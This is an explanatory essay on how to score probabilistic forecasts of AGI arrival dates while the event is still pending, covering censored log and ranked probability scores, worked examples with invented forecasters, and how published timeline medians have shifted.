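Statisticians who study survival times arrive at the same formula. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) reduces the forecast to the same level of detail as the observation. While the arrival date is right-censored, meaning we know only that it is later than today, the method combines all the probability after today into a single outcome, "not yet", and scores the forecaster on that. In the paper's version of the log score, the penalty is −log(1 − F(c)) if the event has not happened by the cut-off c, where F(c) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by then. If it happened at time y, the penalty is −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability density the forecaster gave to that time. For a forecast made in whole years, f(y) is the probability of that year.

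With logarithms to base 2, the unit of the charge is the bit, and each bit halves the number that multiplies your credence.

| Probability spent, with no arrival | Charge in bits | Return on £1 bet against arrival | How often a calibrated forecaster gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | £1.11 | 9 times in 10 |
| 25% | 0.42 | £1.33 | 3 times in 4 |
| 50% (the median passes) | 1.0 | £2 | 1 time in 2 |
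| 80% (the 80% date passes) | 2.3 | £5 | 1 time in 5 |
| 95% (the 95% date passes) | 4.3 | £20 | 1 time in 20 |

The betting column uses an idea from *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). You can test someone's probabilities by betting against them at the odds they imply. The factor by which you multiply your money measures your evidence against those probabilities. At the forecaster's own odds, a £1 bet on "no arrival by the 80% date" returns £5 if it wins. That is decent evidence against the forecast, but people often win bets at those odds even against good bookmakers.

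A critic has to bet against a forecast before the outcome is known. If a critic searches hundreds of old forecasts in 2031 and finds one whose 95% date has just passed, they have not won a twenty-to-one bet, because they chose the forecast after seeing it fail.

The quantity 1 − F(today) is also a P-value, as in an ordinary significance test. It is the probability, if the forecast is right, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which here is no arrival by today. *There are natural scores* (2021), a comment on the betting approach, measures the information against a hypothesis as minus the base-2 logarithm of the P-value, which gives the same penalty in bits. The usual 5% threshold for significance corresponds to the 95% date. Passing the 80% date gives a P-value of 0.2, which very few scientists would accept as a refutation, so anyone who insists on a deadline should at least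 use the 95% date.

The penalty builds up year by year. The earlier invented forecast put 10% on 2027, 20% on 2028, 15% on 2029 and 10% on 2030, its median year. If nothing arrives in 2027, the penalty is 0.15 bits. Only 90% of the probability then remains, so the 20% on 2028 becomes a 22% chance, and a second year without arrival adds 0.36 bits. Another empty year in 2029 adds 0.35, and one in 2030 adds 0.29. The total is 1.15 bits, the same as the formula gives when 55% of the probability was on years that have passed. The median year adds less than either of the two years before it, because the penalty depends on how strongly the forecaster expected arrival in each year and not on where the median falls.

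Some forecasters treat each year without AGI as evidence within the forecast itself. In 2021 Tom Davidson, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns only how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by each later year. Epoch AI, a research group, explains the method as counting failed trials. If each calendar year is one trial, there had been 65 failures by 2021, and each failure affects the estimated chance of success in the next year.

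Davidson also considered counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system as a trial, instead of each year. Then a year in which that amount grows by 10% contains about ten trials, and a year in which it quadruples contains about 139. So a year without the forecast AI can be much stronger evidence during a boom than in the 1970s. The penalty for elapsed time reflects this if the forecaster expected the boom to matter, because they will have put more probability on those years.

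### Three forecasts from the start of 2021

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla each publish a probability distribution over the arrival date of the same milestone at the start of 2021. Asha gives a 40% chance that it arrives by the end of 2026, with a median at the end of 2027. Ben gives 15%, with a median of about 2038. Carla gives 3%, with a median of about 2070. A reader has no reason to prefer any of them, so gives each a credence of one third.

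By the end of 2026 nothing has arrived. The three forecasts gave this outcome 60%, 85% and 97%. The starting credences are equal, so they cancel, and the new ones are these numbers divided by their sum:

0.60 + 0.85 + 0.97 = 2.42

Asha: 0.60 / 2.42 ≈ 25%

Ben: 0.85 / 2.42 ≈ 35%

Carla: 0.97 / 2.42 ≈ 40%

Six years of waiting have changed the reader's odds only slightly. Asha had put 40% of her probability on those years and Carla almost none, yet the reader favours Carla by only 1.6 to 1. A reader who began with even a mild preference for Asha, say two to one, would still favour her.

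Now suppose the milestone arrives in 2028. In 2021, Asha gave that year a 10% probability, Ben 3% and Carla 0.6%. The same calculation with these numbers gives the last row of the table.

| | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median stated in 2021 | End of 2027 | About 2038 | About 2070 |
| Probability spent by the end of 2026 | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Charge at the end of 2026, no arrival | 0.74 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.04 bits |
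| Reader's credence at the end of 2026 | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Probability given to arrival in 2028 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Total charge if it arrives in 2028 | 3.3 bits | 5.1 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Reader's credence after arrival in 2028 | 74% | 22% | 4% |

Asha wins easily, even though her median date had already passed. A critic who declared her wrong on 1 January 2028 would have had to retract that within the year.

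The final row accounts for the years in which nothing happened, because Asha's 10% for 2028 already includes them. She gave a 60% chance to no arrival by the end of 2026, a five-in-six chance to no arrival in 2027 if there had been none before, and a one-in-five chance to arrival in 2028 if there had been none by the end of 2027. Multiplying these gives 10%. Her penalty is 0.74 bits for the first six years, 0.26 for 2027 and 2.32 for 2028, which adds up to 3.32.

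Even a forecaster whose 80% date has passed can still score best. Suppose Asha had put 10% on every year from 2027 to 2030, which makes the end of 2030 her 80% date, and then 4% on 2031. Ben stays at 3% a year and Carla at 0.6%. If 2030 ends with no arrival, Carla leads Asha by 4.7 to 1. If the milestone then arrives in 2031, Asha leads Carla by almost 7 to 1 and is narrowly ahead of Ben. Had she put only 2% on 2031, Ben would have won. Once the milestone has arrived, the winner is whoever gave the most probability to the actual year, regardless of whose median or 80% date came before it.

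### Why the longest forecast leads until arrival

Until AGI arrives, the forecaster who gave the least probability to the years that have passed always leads on this measure. This is usually the person with the longest timeline, but the ranking depends on F(today), not the median, and someone with a late median can still have put a lot of probability on the near years. Leading at this stage takes no skill, because someone who puts no probability on AGI arriving at any date has no penalty until it arrives. If it does arrive, their penalty is infinite.

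This isn't unfair to people with short timelines, because the stakes are lopsided too. Consider just the question of arrival by the end of 2026. If nothing arrives, Carla gains 0.69 bits on Asha. If it does arrive, Asha, who gave it 40% where Carla gave it 3%, gains 3.74 bits. By Asha's own probabilities her expected gain is

0.4 × 3.74 − 0.6 × 0.69 ≈ 1.08 bits

So in 2021 Asha expected to come out ahead on average, even though she thought she would more likely than not be trailing at the end of 2026. Carla would also accept the contest, because she expects, by her own probabilities, to gain about 0.56 bits.

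A real bet shows the same lopsidedness on a question that has since resolved. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. He calculated in advance how much credit each of them would gain, taking Yudkowsky's number as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit on Christiano, because 16% is twice 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit on Yudkowsky, because 92% is barely more than 84%. No AI won gold in 2022, 2023 or 2024, so a ranking at the end of 2024 would probably have put Christiano slightly ahead. In 2025 the related prediction market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky gained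 the 1 bit.

Christiano first suggested that readers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky if he won the bet. A commenter thought this was far too much and suggested a factor of more like 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, while people really want to compare the models of the world behind the two guesses. The same caution applies to Asha and Carla. The 74% is the credence in Asha's published distribution, among the three, as an account of when this milestone arrives, not the probability that Asha is the better thinker about AI in general.

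Early arrival counts against long forecasts just as late arrival counts against short ones. Carla put 0.6% on each of 2027 and 2028, which brought her total for arrival by the end of 2028 to only 4.2%. The milestone therefore came before her 5% date, which should embarrass her about as much as reaching the 95% date without it would embarrass Asha. Arrival in 2028 favours Asha over Carla by about 17 to 1. Without arrival, the odds would favour Carla by that much only at around Asha's 95% date. If Carla had given 10% to arrival by then, the ratio would be 0.90 to 0.05, or 18 to 1. Evidence against a long forecast arrives nearly all at once, instead of building up slowly over many years as it does against a short one, so people with long timelines can easily feel that the record supports them more than it does.

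### Disagreeing with a forecast and scoring it

Someone might reasonably object that they don't have to wait. If Carla's median of 2070 looks absurd given what AI systems can already do, why should anyone still give her 40%?

The reader's 40% credence in Asha came only from equal starting credences and the fact that nothing had arrived, so other good evidence can change it. Suppose the reader also decides that the progress in AI since 2021 is three times as likely if Asha is right as if Carla is right. Then the odds are 3 × 0.60 to 0.97, or about 1.9 to 1 in Asha's favour. Although the years without an arrival counted against Asha, the reader can still believe Asha more than Carla.

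But the factor of three is the reader's own judgement. Carla published a distribution over arrival dates and made no forecast of what AI would be able to do in 2026, so nobody can look up how likely she thought AI's 2026 abilities were. A score uses only the numbers a forecaster stated. Everything else is an argument about what will happen, and that argument can also be wrong.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges a forecast wrong before its date has passed. Bio Anchors is a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra that estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI, with a central date in the 2050s. The essay calls that date no longer plausible and the model's conclusion twenty years too late, while noting that nobody has invented AGI yet. Its main evidence is the growth of effective compute, which is computing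 power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Cotra's model and a later version by Davidson put that growth at about 3.6-fold a year, but it was actually about 10.7-fold. With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's version gives AGI in 2030.

That is a strong reason to expect AGI before the 2050s, but it is not a score for the 2050s date. According to the essay, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median, so it had put less than 10% of its probability on AGI by 2026. The penalty for the years that have passed without AGI is therefore under 0.15 bits. If progress stalled and AGI came in 2053, the forecast would score very well and the essay's verdict would be wrong. A grader can already mark the growth rate wrong, because it was a forecast about years that are now over.

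People with short timelines can fairly ask for the same treatment. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, more than a year before the window would close. He argued from trends in what AI systems could do, but left the verdict of "falsified" for July 2027. If no powerful AI exists then, his 94% against Anthropic's supposed 50% will favour him by about 1.9 to 1. If it does exist, the odds will favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1. He could therefore gain less than one bit or lose about three.

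## Which scoring rules work while the event is still pending?

The penalty for elapsed time is one way to score a forecast before its event happens. Statisticians have several others, including two that also account for when the forecaster expected the event. But many formulas that look just as fair give forecasters a reason to publish something they don't believe, and it is easy to pick one by accident while the event is pending.

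### Why honesty has to pay

A scoring rule that isn't proper can look reasonable and still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives an example with a die. Suppose your score is the probability you gave to what happened, and higher is better. You believe the chance of rolling a six is one in six, or about 17%. Your average score is 0.72 if you report 17%, but 0.80 if you report 5%. The log score removes this incentive. Expressed as a penalty, where lower is better, it averages 0.45 if you report 17%, 0.54 if you report 5% and 0.50 if you report 30%.

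Questions with a deadline can spoil even the log score, because "Will AGI arrive before 2030?" can resolve to yes at any time but can resolve to no only at the end. Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over the life of a question. Take a question that is open for two years, and a forecaster who sees a 20% chance that the event happens exactly one year in, and no chance that it happens later. If the website averages only over the time before the question resolves, the first year's forecast makes up the whole score after a yes but only half of it after a no. The report that minimizes the expected penalty in the first year is then

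0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

The forecaster therefore has an incentive to exaggerate at first, then lower the number once the first year has passed. Metaculus prevents this by always averaging scores over the question's scheduled length, counting the time after an early resolution as zero. The first year's forecast then has the same weight whether the question resolves yes or no, so 20% is again the best forecast to report. The drawback is that people who correctly predicted an early event get oddly small scores.

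### Grading only the finished cases

Scoring forecasts only after the event happens rewards people for always predicting it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how the public often checks forecasts only after an extreme event, especially one that forecasters failed to predict. If nobody checks at other times, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. Likewise, if AGI forecasts are scored only once AGI arrives, a forecaster does best by saying "next year" every year. Scoring them only when their date passes without AGI instead rewards naming a date too distant for anyone to check.

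*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that sorting cases by outcome is misleading even when the grader keeps all of them. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 100 milestones, and 30 of them arrive. A critic who looks only at those 30 will complain that 30% was far too low, and one who looks only at the other 70 will complain that it was too high. Any calibrated forecaster would face both complaints, because the critics chose their cases by the result.

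### Cutting the forecast off where the observation stops

Combining all the probability after the evaluation date into "not yet" works with other proper scores as well as the log score. This cuts the forecast off at the same date as the observation, and the scorer can then apply an ordinary proper score to the result.

*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general version to judge forecasts on a chosen range of outcomes, such as extreme stock market losses. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) adapted it to forecasts of dates and gave a short proof. The proof replaces the arrival date with the earlier of the arrival date and the evaluation date. This is an ordinary uncertain quantity, and everyone will know its value on the evaluation date. A forecaster's honest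 distribution for it is their honest forecast, with the probability of all later dates moved to the evaluation date. So any score that is proper for ordinary quantities also favours honesty here, but only about dates up to the evaluation date.

Rescaling each forecast's probability before the cut-off to add up to 100% allows the forecasts' shapes to be compared, but it discards how likely each forecaster thought arrival was by then. In 2021, the invented forecasters Asha, Ben and Carla gave 40%, 15% and 3% to arrival by the end of 2026. If each spread that probability evenly over the six years, rescaling makes their forecasts for those years identical, so any scoring rule gives all three the same score.

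The opposite mistake is to give a forecaster a penalty of −log f(y) if the event arrives at time y and no penalty if it doesn't, where f(y) is the probability density they gave to that time. Putting more probability on the near years can then improve their score but never worsen it. De Punder and colleagues give an example in which the true chance of landing in the range of interest is 2/5. One forecast puts the chance at 2/5 and another puts it at 3/5. Rescaling scores them equally, and penalising only events inside the range favours the 3/5 forecast. Cutting off correctly favours the 2/5 forecast, because the 3/5 forecast gets a larger penalty whenever the outcome lands outside the range.

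### Three formulas

Let c be the time from the forecast to the evaluation date, y be the time from the forecast to arrival, and F(s) be the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by time s. All three scores below are penalties.

The **censored log score** is the penalty for elapsed time, −log(1 − F(c)), while the event is pending, and −log f(y) once it has happened.

**Threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score.** For every moment s up to the evaluation date, ask whether the event had arrived by then. Give the forecaster a Brier score on that question, and add up the scores:

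∫₀ᶜ (A(s) − F(s))² ds

Here A(s) is 1 if the event has happened by time s and 0 otherwise. While the event is pending, A(s) is always 0, so the penalty is the area under the square of the forecaster's cumulative curve. If time is measured in years, the score is too. If the curve reached 50% exactly four years ago and has stayed flat since, the penalty for those four years is 0.5² × 4 = 1 year.

**Threshold-weighted quantile score.** This one needs only a single percentile date. Let x be the time to the date by which the forecaster gave probability p of arrival. Replace x and y with c wherever they are later than c, and call the results x′ and y′. The penalty is

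p × (y′ − x′) if x′ is earlier than y′

(1 − p) × (x′ − y′) otherwise

While the event is pending, y′ equals c, so a percentile date that has not passed has a penalty of zero. Once the date passes, the penalty grows by p years for each year the event remains pending, which is 0.5 years for a median and 0.8 years for an 80% date.

### Asha, Ben and Carla at the end of 2026

The earliest of the three medians, Asha's, is the end of 2027, so none has passed and each scores zero. Ranking the forecasters by their medians therefore gives a three-way tie, and no formula can break it without adding something that the forecasters didn't say or that hasn't happened. Real forecasts with medians of December 2030, January 2035 and 2042 also all score zero while the AI in question has not arrived.

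Their full distributions, however, would score as follows at the end of 2026 if probability built up evenly over the six years.

| Penalty at the end of 2026, no arrival | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.74 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Ranked probability score | 0.32 years | 0.045 years | 0.002 years |
| Quantile score for the 10% date | 0.45 years | 0.20 years | 0 |
| Quantile score for the 25% date | 0.56 years | 0 | 0 |
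| Quantile score for the median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asha's cumulative probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.4 over six years. The average of its square is 0.4² / 3, and multiplying that by six years gives a ranked probability score of 0.32. Her 10% date was the middle of 2022 and Ben's was the end of 2024, so those dates passed 4.5 and 2 years ago. Carla's 10% date has not yet passed. Publishing a 10% date along with a median therefore lets graders start scoring a forecast much sooner.

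The log and ranked probability scores give the same order here, but they can disagree. Suppose Dan had put 30% on 2021 and nothing on the next five years. His log penalty is 0.51 bits, which is better than Asha's because he put less total probability on the years that have passed. His ranked probability score is 0.48 years, which is worse than hers because he put that 30% on a year so long ago. Both scores are proper, but this guarantees only that the true distribution does best on average, so they can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse.

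*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains that, for continuous quantities, the log score is essentially the only smooth proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. The paper also suggests that it might seem unreasonable for other features of a forecast to matter, which is a reason to prefer the log score. The objection is that near misses should earn some credit. If AGI arrives in December 2028, the ranked probability score gives credit for having put a lot of probability on January 2029, but the log score doesn't. The ranked probability score also needs no probability density, so a grader can calculate it directly from thousands of simulated arrival dates.

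But the ranked probability score can be slow to favor the forecaster who gave the most probability to the year the milestone arrived. Suppose it arrives in the middle of 2028 and a grader calculates the scores at the end of that year, with each forecaster's probability spread evenly within each year. Asha gave 10% to each of 2027 and 2028, Ben 3% and Carla 0.6%. Ben has the best score, 0.41 years, followed by Carla with 0.46 and Asha with 0.75. The score penalized Asha's higher probabilities for the seven and a half years before the milestone arrived and has favored them for only half a year since. If Asha had put another 10% on 2029 and Ben another 3%, she would overtake him only in about September 2029. By the log score, she leads as soon as the milestone arrives.

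### An experiment with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct probability distribution for AGI's arrival date, so a test of scoring rules needs an artificial event. Taggart and colleagues simulated the failure of 10,000 products from an assembly line. Each product's lifetime is the sum of three random durations, which average 3, 2 and 1 months. Five invented forecasters predict when each product will fail, and they differ in how many of the durations they have seen and in whether they are right about the rest.

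Hannah knows the first two parts and has the correct distribution for the third, so a sound score must rank her first. It must also rank Muli, who knows the first part, ahead of Lucy, who knows only the overall distribution. Penny and Omar also know the first two parts, but Penny expects the third to last half its true average, and Omar expects it to last three times its true average. The table gives the forecasters' average ranked probability scores in months.

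| Forecaster | Finished cases only, at month 4 | Valid score, at month 6 | Valid score, at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah (best informed, no bias) | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny (biased towards early dates) | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar (biased towards late dates) | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Muli (less informed, no bias) | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Lucy (least informed, no bias) | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |

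About 21% of the products had failed by month 4. Scoring only those products puts Penny first, because all of them failed early and her forecasts always lean early. A forecaster who knew about this rule would score best by always forecasting certain failure before month 4. The valid score at month 6 includes the products that are still working, and Hannah returns to first place.

The published "survival-CRPS" rule contains a less obvious version of the mistake. It gives a pending case the correct penalty, but scores a finished case on the forecaster's whole distribution, including dates after the cut-off. The forecast for those later dates therefore affects the score only if the event happened by the cut-off, so a forecaster gains by claiming that anything still pending then will happen immediately afterwards. In the experiment, with a cut-off at month 2, this rule also puts Penny ahead of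 Hannah, by 0.005 to 0.007.

Even with a valid score, Omar and Muli swap places between month 6 and month 12. Omar is ahead at month 6 because he has seen two of the three parts, and this extra knowledge helps most with products that fail early. By month 12 Muli is ahead, because Omar tends to predict failures too late. Taggart and colleagues traced the change by plotting the Brier score at each date separately. Omar does better on questions up to about six and a half months, and Muli does better on those beyond seven. A maintenance engineer should therefore use Omar's forecasts for a decision at month 5 and Muli's for one at month 10.

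The choice of rule also matters. At month 12, Omar still has a better log score than Muli (1.397 against 1.827). A critic who chooses the rule and the evaluation date after seeing the results can therefore often pick which imperfect forecaster wins, even with valid scores. Fixing the rule and the date in advance prevents this.

### Means, most likely years and "never"

Percentile dates can still be scored when a forecast is cut off at the evaluation date, but the mean cannot. If a forecaster's median falls before the evaluation date, the part of the forecast before that date is enough to find it. If the median falls later, the score uses only that fact, which the cut-off forecast shows. Intervals between two percentile dates can also be scored. Their score is a penalty for width, counted only up to the cut-off, plus a penalty for how far the observation falls outside the interval.

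The mean depends on dates that haven't arrived yet. Earlier, moving the last 10% of an invented forecast from 2075 to 2175 raised its mean from 2035.7 to 2045.7. If two forecasters each believe one of these versions, they agree on the probability that the event will happen by any date up to the end of 2050. Any score based on what has happened by then therefore has the same best report for both of them. That report can't be both 2035.7 and 2045.7, so at least one forecaster has a reason to misstate their mean. Taggart and colleagues prove that this problem affects every possible scoring formula.

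The mode is even harder to score. For a continuous date, no scoring rule makes the mode the best report, even once every arrival date is known. A rule can work for the most likely window of a fixed length, such as twelve months, when the arrival dates are known, but not under a cut-off. Whether 2027 was the most likely window depends on how much probability belonged in later windows, which is still unknown. This is another reason not to grade a forecaster on the most likely year while the event is pending.

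A forecast that gives some probability to "never" is easy to score. Its cumulative curve levels off below 100%, and at the cut-off "never" and "later" both count as "not yet". Suppose Eve agrees with Ben about every year to the end of 2026, but gives all of her remaining 85% to "never". She and Ben have identical scores on that date. If the event stays pending, Ben's penalty then grows because he gave probability to the following years, while Eve's log penalty stops growing. If the event arrives in one of those years, her log penalty is infinite. She has no finite median, but a grader can treat her median as later than any cut-off, so it scores zero for as long as the event is pending.

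This doesn't specifically confirm Eve's belief in "never", because at any evaluation date she scores the same as someone who put the 85% a thousand years later. Metaculus scores its date questions similarly. Each question has an upper bound, and if the event doesn't happen by that date, forecasters are scored on the total probability they put beyond it, regardless of how they spread it. Metaculus also adds a small uniform density to every distribution, so people like Eve don't get an infinite penalty if the event happens within the range.

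### When evaluation dates vary

These guarantees assume a fixed evaluation date, but forecasts can run for different lengths of time before it. If a grader decides to score every forecast on 31 December 2030, one from 2021 runs for about ten years and one from 2026 for about five, but the forecasters' results don't influence either length.

Scores can become unreliable when the reason for stopping is connected to the arrival date. Jonkers and colleagues require the arrival date and the cut-off time to be independent, given the information recorded about each case. Their medical example is a forecast of kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ends when the patient leaves the ward or dies. Unrecorded differences in how ill patients are may affect both when injury occurs and when they leave. A grader can still calculate a score, but the true distribution may no longer get the best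 average score, and the data alone generally can't show how large the distortion is.

A record of AI forecasts could break the condition in much the same way. Imagine a website that drops questions about AI milestones when its editors hear that a laboratory has given up on them. The dropped questions would tend to be the ones with late arrival dates, so treating them like any other unfinished case would be a mistake. (A pause that delays the milestone itself is a different problem, because it changes the arrival date, not just how long people watch for it.)

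When cut-off times are random but independent, the log score needs no change, but the ranked probability score does. Once the event has happened, the grader doesn't know how long they would have kept watching if it hadn't. Jonkers and colleagues therefore average over the possible cut-off times, using the same distribution for every forecaster.

Some scores instead fill in a missing outcome using the forecast under evaluation. In one simulation, half of the events happened in a middle period and half at the very end. The simulation compared the true forecast with four others, which put between 0.1% and 5% on the middle period and nearly everything else at the end. When the score used each forecaster's own distribution to fill in the unfinished cases, the true forecast came last of the five on a ranked probability score, with 6.25 against 4.60 for the best of the others (lower is better).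 When the score used the same adjustment for everyone, the true forecast came first. People make the same mistake informally when they credit a forecaster for a pending prediction because the forecaster's own model implies that it will come true.

### Averages and a single event

All of these guarantees concern averages over many cases, and AGI is one case. Propriety means that a forecaster with the true distribution would do best on average if the same situation were repeated many times, but they might not do best this time. Even if Asha's forecast is exactly right, she would most likely be last of the three at the end of 2026.

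Having too few cases is a bigger problem than having unfinished ones. Taggart and colleagues also compared two real systems for predicting when an Australian river would reach flood level within seven days. In over 81% of the 665 forecast cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood threshold in that time. The two systems' valid ranked probability scores for that threshold, 3.29 and 3.74 hours, still differed significantly at the 5% level.

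Comparing forecasters on a summary such as the 90% date takes far more cases when that date mostly falls after the cut-off. In the assembly-line experiment at month 6, Lucy's and Muli's 90% dates both fell after the cut-off for about 97% of products, so the two forecasters tied on nearly all of them. Their average scores were too close to separate with 10,000 products, and Muli came out reliably ahead only when the simulation ran to 500,000.

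Even ten milestones would make a large difference for Asha. Suppose she and Carla had given their 40% and 3% to each of ten unrelated milestones, and 40% was the correct probability for each. On the log score for arrival by the end of 2026, Asha gains 3.74 bits on Carla for each milestone that arrives and loses 0.69 for each that doesn't. She therefore leads if at least two of the ten arrive, so her chance of leading is about 95%, compared with 40% for a single milestone. Ten AI milestones would help her less, because whatever delays one is likely to delay the others.

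## Is moving the date a correction or an evasion?

A forecaster who learns only that AGI hasn't arrived yet has to move their median later, because some of the dates they considered possible have passed. When Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved to the end of 2030 in January 2026, newspapers treated the new date as a retraction. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article relaying the Guardian's, said in its headline that he had changed his mind, which was true but doesn't follow from the later date alone.

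### How far waiting alone moves a median

To update a forecast on nothing but the passage of time, remove the probability on past dates and scale up the rest to 100%. The new median splits the remaining probability in half. On the original cumulative curve, it is the date m at which

F(m) = (1 + F(today)) / 2

Suppose a forecaster put 40% of their probability on dates that have now passed without the event. Half of the remaining 60% is 30%, so the new median is the original 70% date. Asha is in this position at the end of 2026. If she had put 10% on each year from 2027 to 2030, her median would move from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 without any news about AI.

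The size of the shift depends on the shape of the forecast. The three forecasters below all began with a median of ten years, and five years have passed without an arrival.

| Original forecast | Probability spent after five years | New median, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over twenty years | 25% | 12.5 years |
| Constant chance of 6.7% a year | 29% | 15 years |
| Chance that falls with each failure, F(t) = t / (t + 10) | 33% | 20 years |

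If the yearly chance is constant, the median is always ten years away. The third forecaster's median moves two years later for every year that passes. This is the right response if each year without success is evidence that the problem is hard, as in Davidson's method of counting failed trials, even though it looks like bad faith.

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast less uncertain. Its staff replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily grow if the dates move later, because the probability then spreads over more years.

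A forecaster who keeps moving the date later still accumulates a penalty. Someone who always says "ten years away", with a constant yearly chance, loses 0.1 bits for each year without an arrival, and takes about 43 years to reach 4.3 bits, the penalty for passing a 95% date. Someone who always says "two years away" loses 0.5 bits a year and reaches 4.3 bits in less than nine years. Publishing a new forecast doesn't cancel the penalty from the old one, because a grader can score each year against the forecast that stood when the year began.

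### How three forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. The main entries are below, and the last row applies a shift the group announced in April 2026.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 (inferred) | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (inferred) | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
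| July 2022 | 2029 (stated for early 2022) | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No entry |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 comes from a single forecast, a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which Lifland thinks "maybe means something like" a median of 2070. The November 2020 entry was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI, so the change of milestone may explain some of the apparent twenty-year drop that year.

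Waiting can only push a median later, so none of the shortening up to 2025 can come from elapsed time. Lifland gives reasons for most of his moves. In 2022, the reason was that he had badly underestimated AI progress on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. In late 2024, early versions of the group's own model gave shorter timelines than he expected. He has forgotten exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines, which would mean that his evidence included other people's opinions.

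A date that doesn't move also needs an explanation. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in December 2022 and still 2027 in January 2025. With a constant yearly chance, his median would have moved to about 2029 over those two years. So either he had put very little probability on 2023 and 2024, or he saw enough progress to offset that shift.

In the nine months after April 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. If the yearly chance were constant, nine months of waiting would move a median by only nine months. Waiting explains even less of Kokotajlo's move, because he thought 2027 was the most likely year and presumably put little probability on 2025. Most of each move was therefore a real change of view. Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and, later, results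 from its replacement. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said in the article HotNews.ro relayed that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realized how uneven AI's performance was.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their AGI medians came forward by about a year and a half. Much of the change came from measurements by METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this length's doubling time from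 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

A sceptic should look hardest at changes like that cut from three years to one. The required task length is a judgement, unlike the doubling time, which is a measurement that others can check, and a forecaster could adjust it to get almost any date. But Kokotajlo announced the change and gave his reason, so a critic can argue with it. It would have been an evasion if he had quietly redefined the Automated Coder or denied holding the earlier view.

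Metaculus's forecasts also moved in both directions. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in a copy from early 2025, and June 2033 by the end of October 2025. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has April 2033 in a saved copy from late February 2026 and September 2032 in a copy from mid-March. In late July the Metaculus median was October 2032.

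The crowd also publishes 25% and 75% dates, which allow a crude estimate of how far waiting alone moved the median. In early 2025 it gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026. If that probability was spread evenly, about 11% fell on dates that had passed by the end of October 2025. Ruling out those dates would have moved the median to the original 55% date, around the end of 2031. Waiting therefore explains about half of the three-year slide, and probably less, since the probability is likely to be denser just after the median than further out. The same calculation for October 2025 to July 2026 predicts that the median would move about a year and a half later. It actually moved eight months earlier, so something else must have more than offset the effect of waiting.

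The forecast for a nearer milestone moved the other way over the same nine months. The median in Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a Metaculus question with easier criteria, moved ten months later, from October 2027 to August 2028. A constant yearly chance would produce roughly the same shift without any news.

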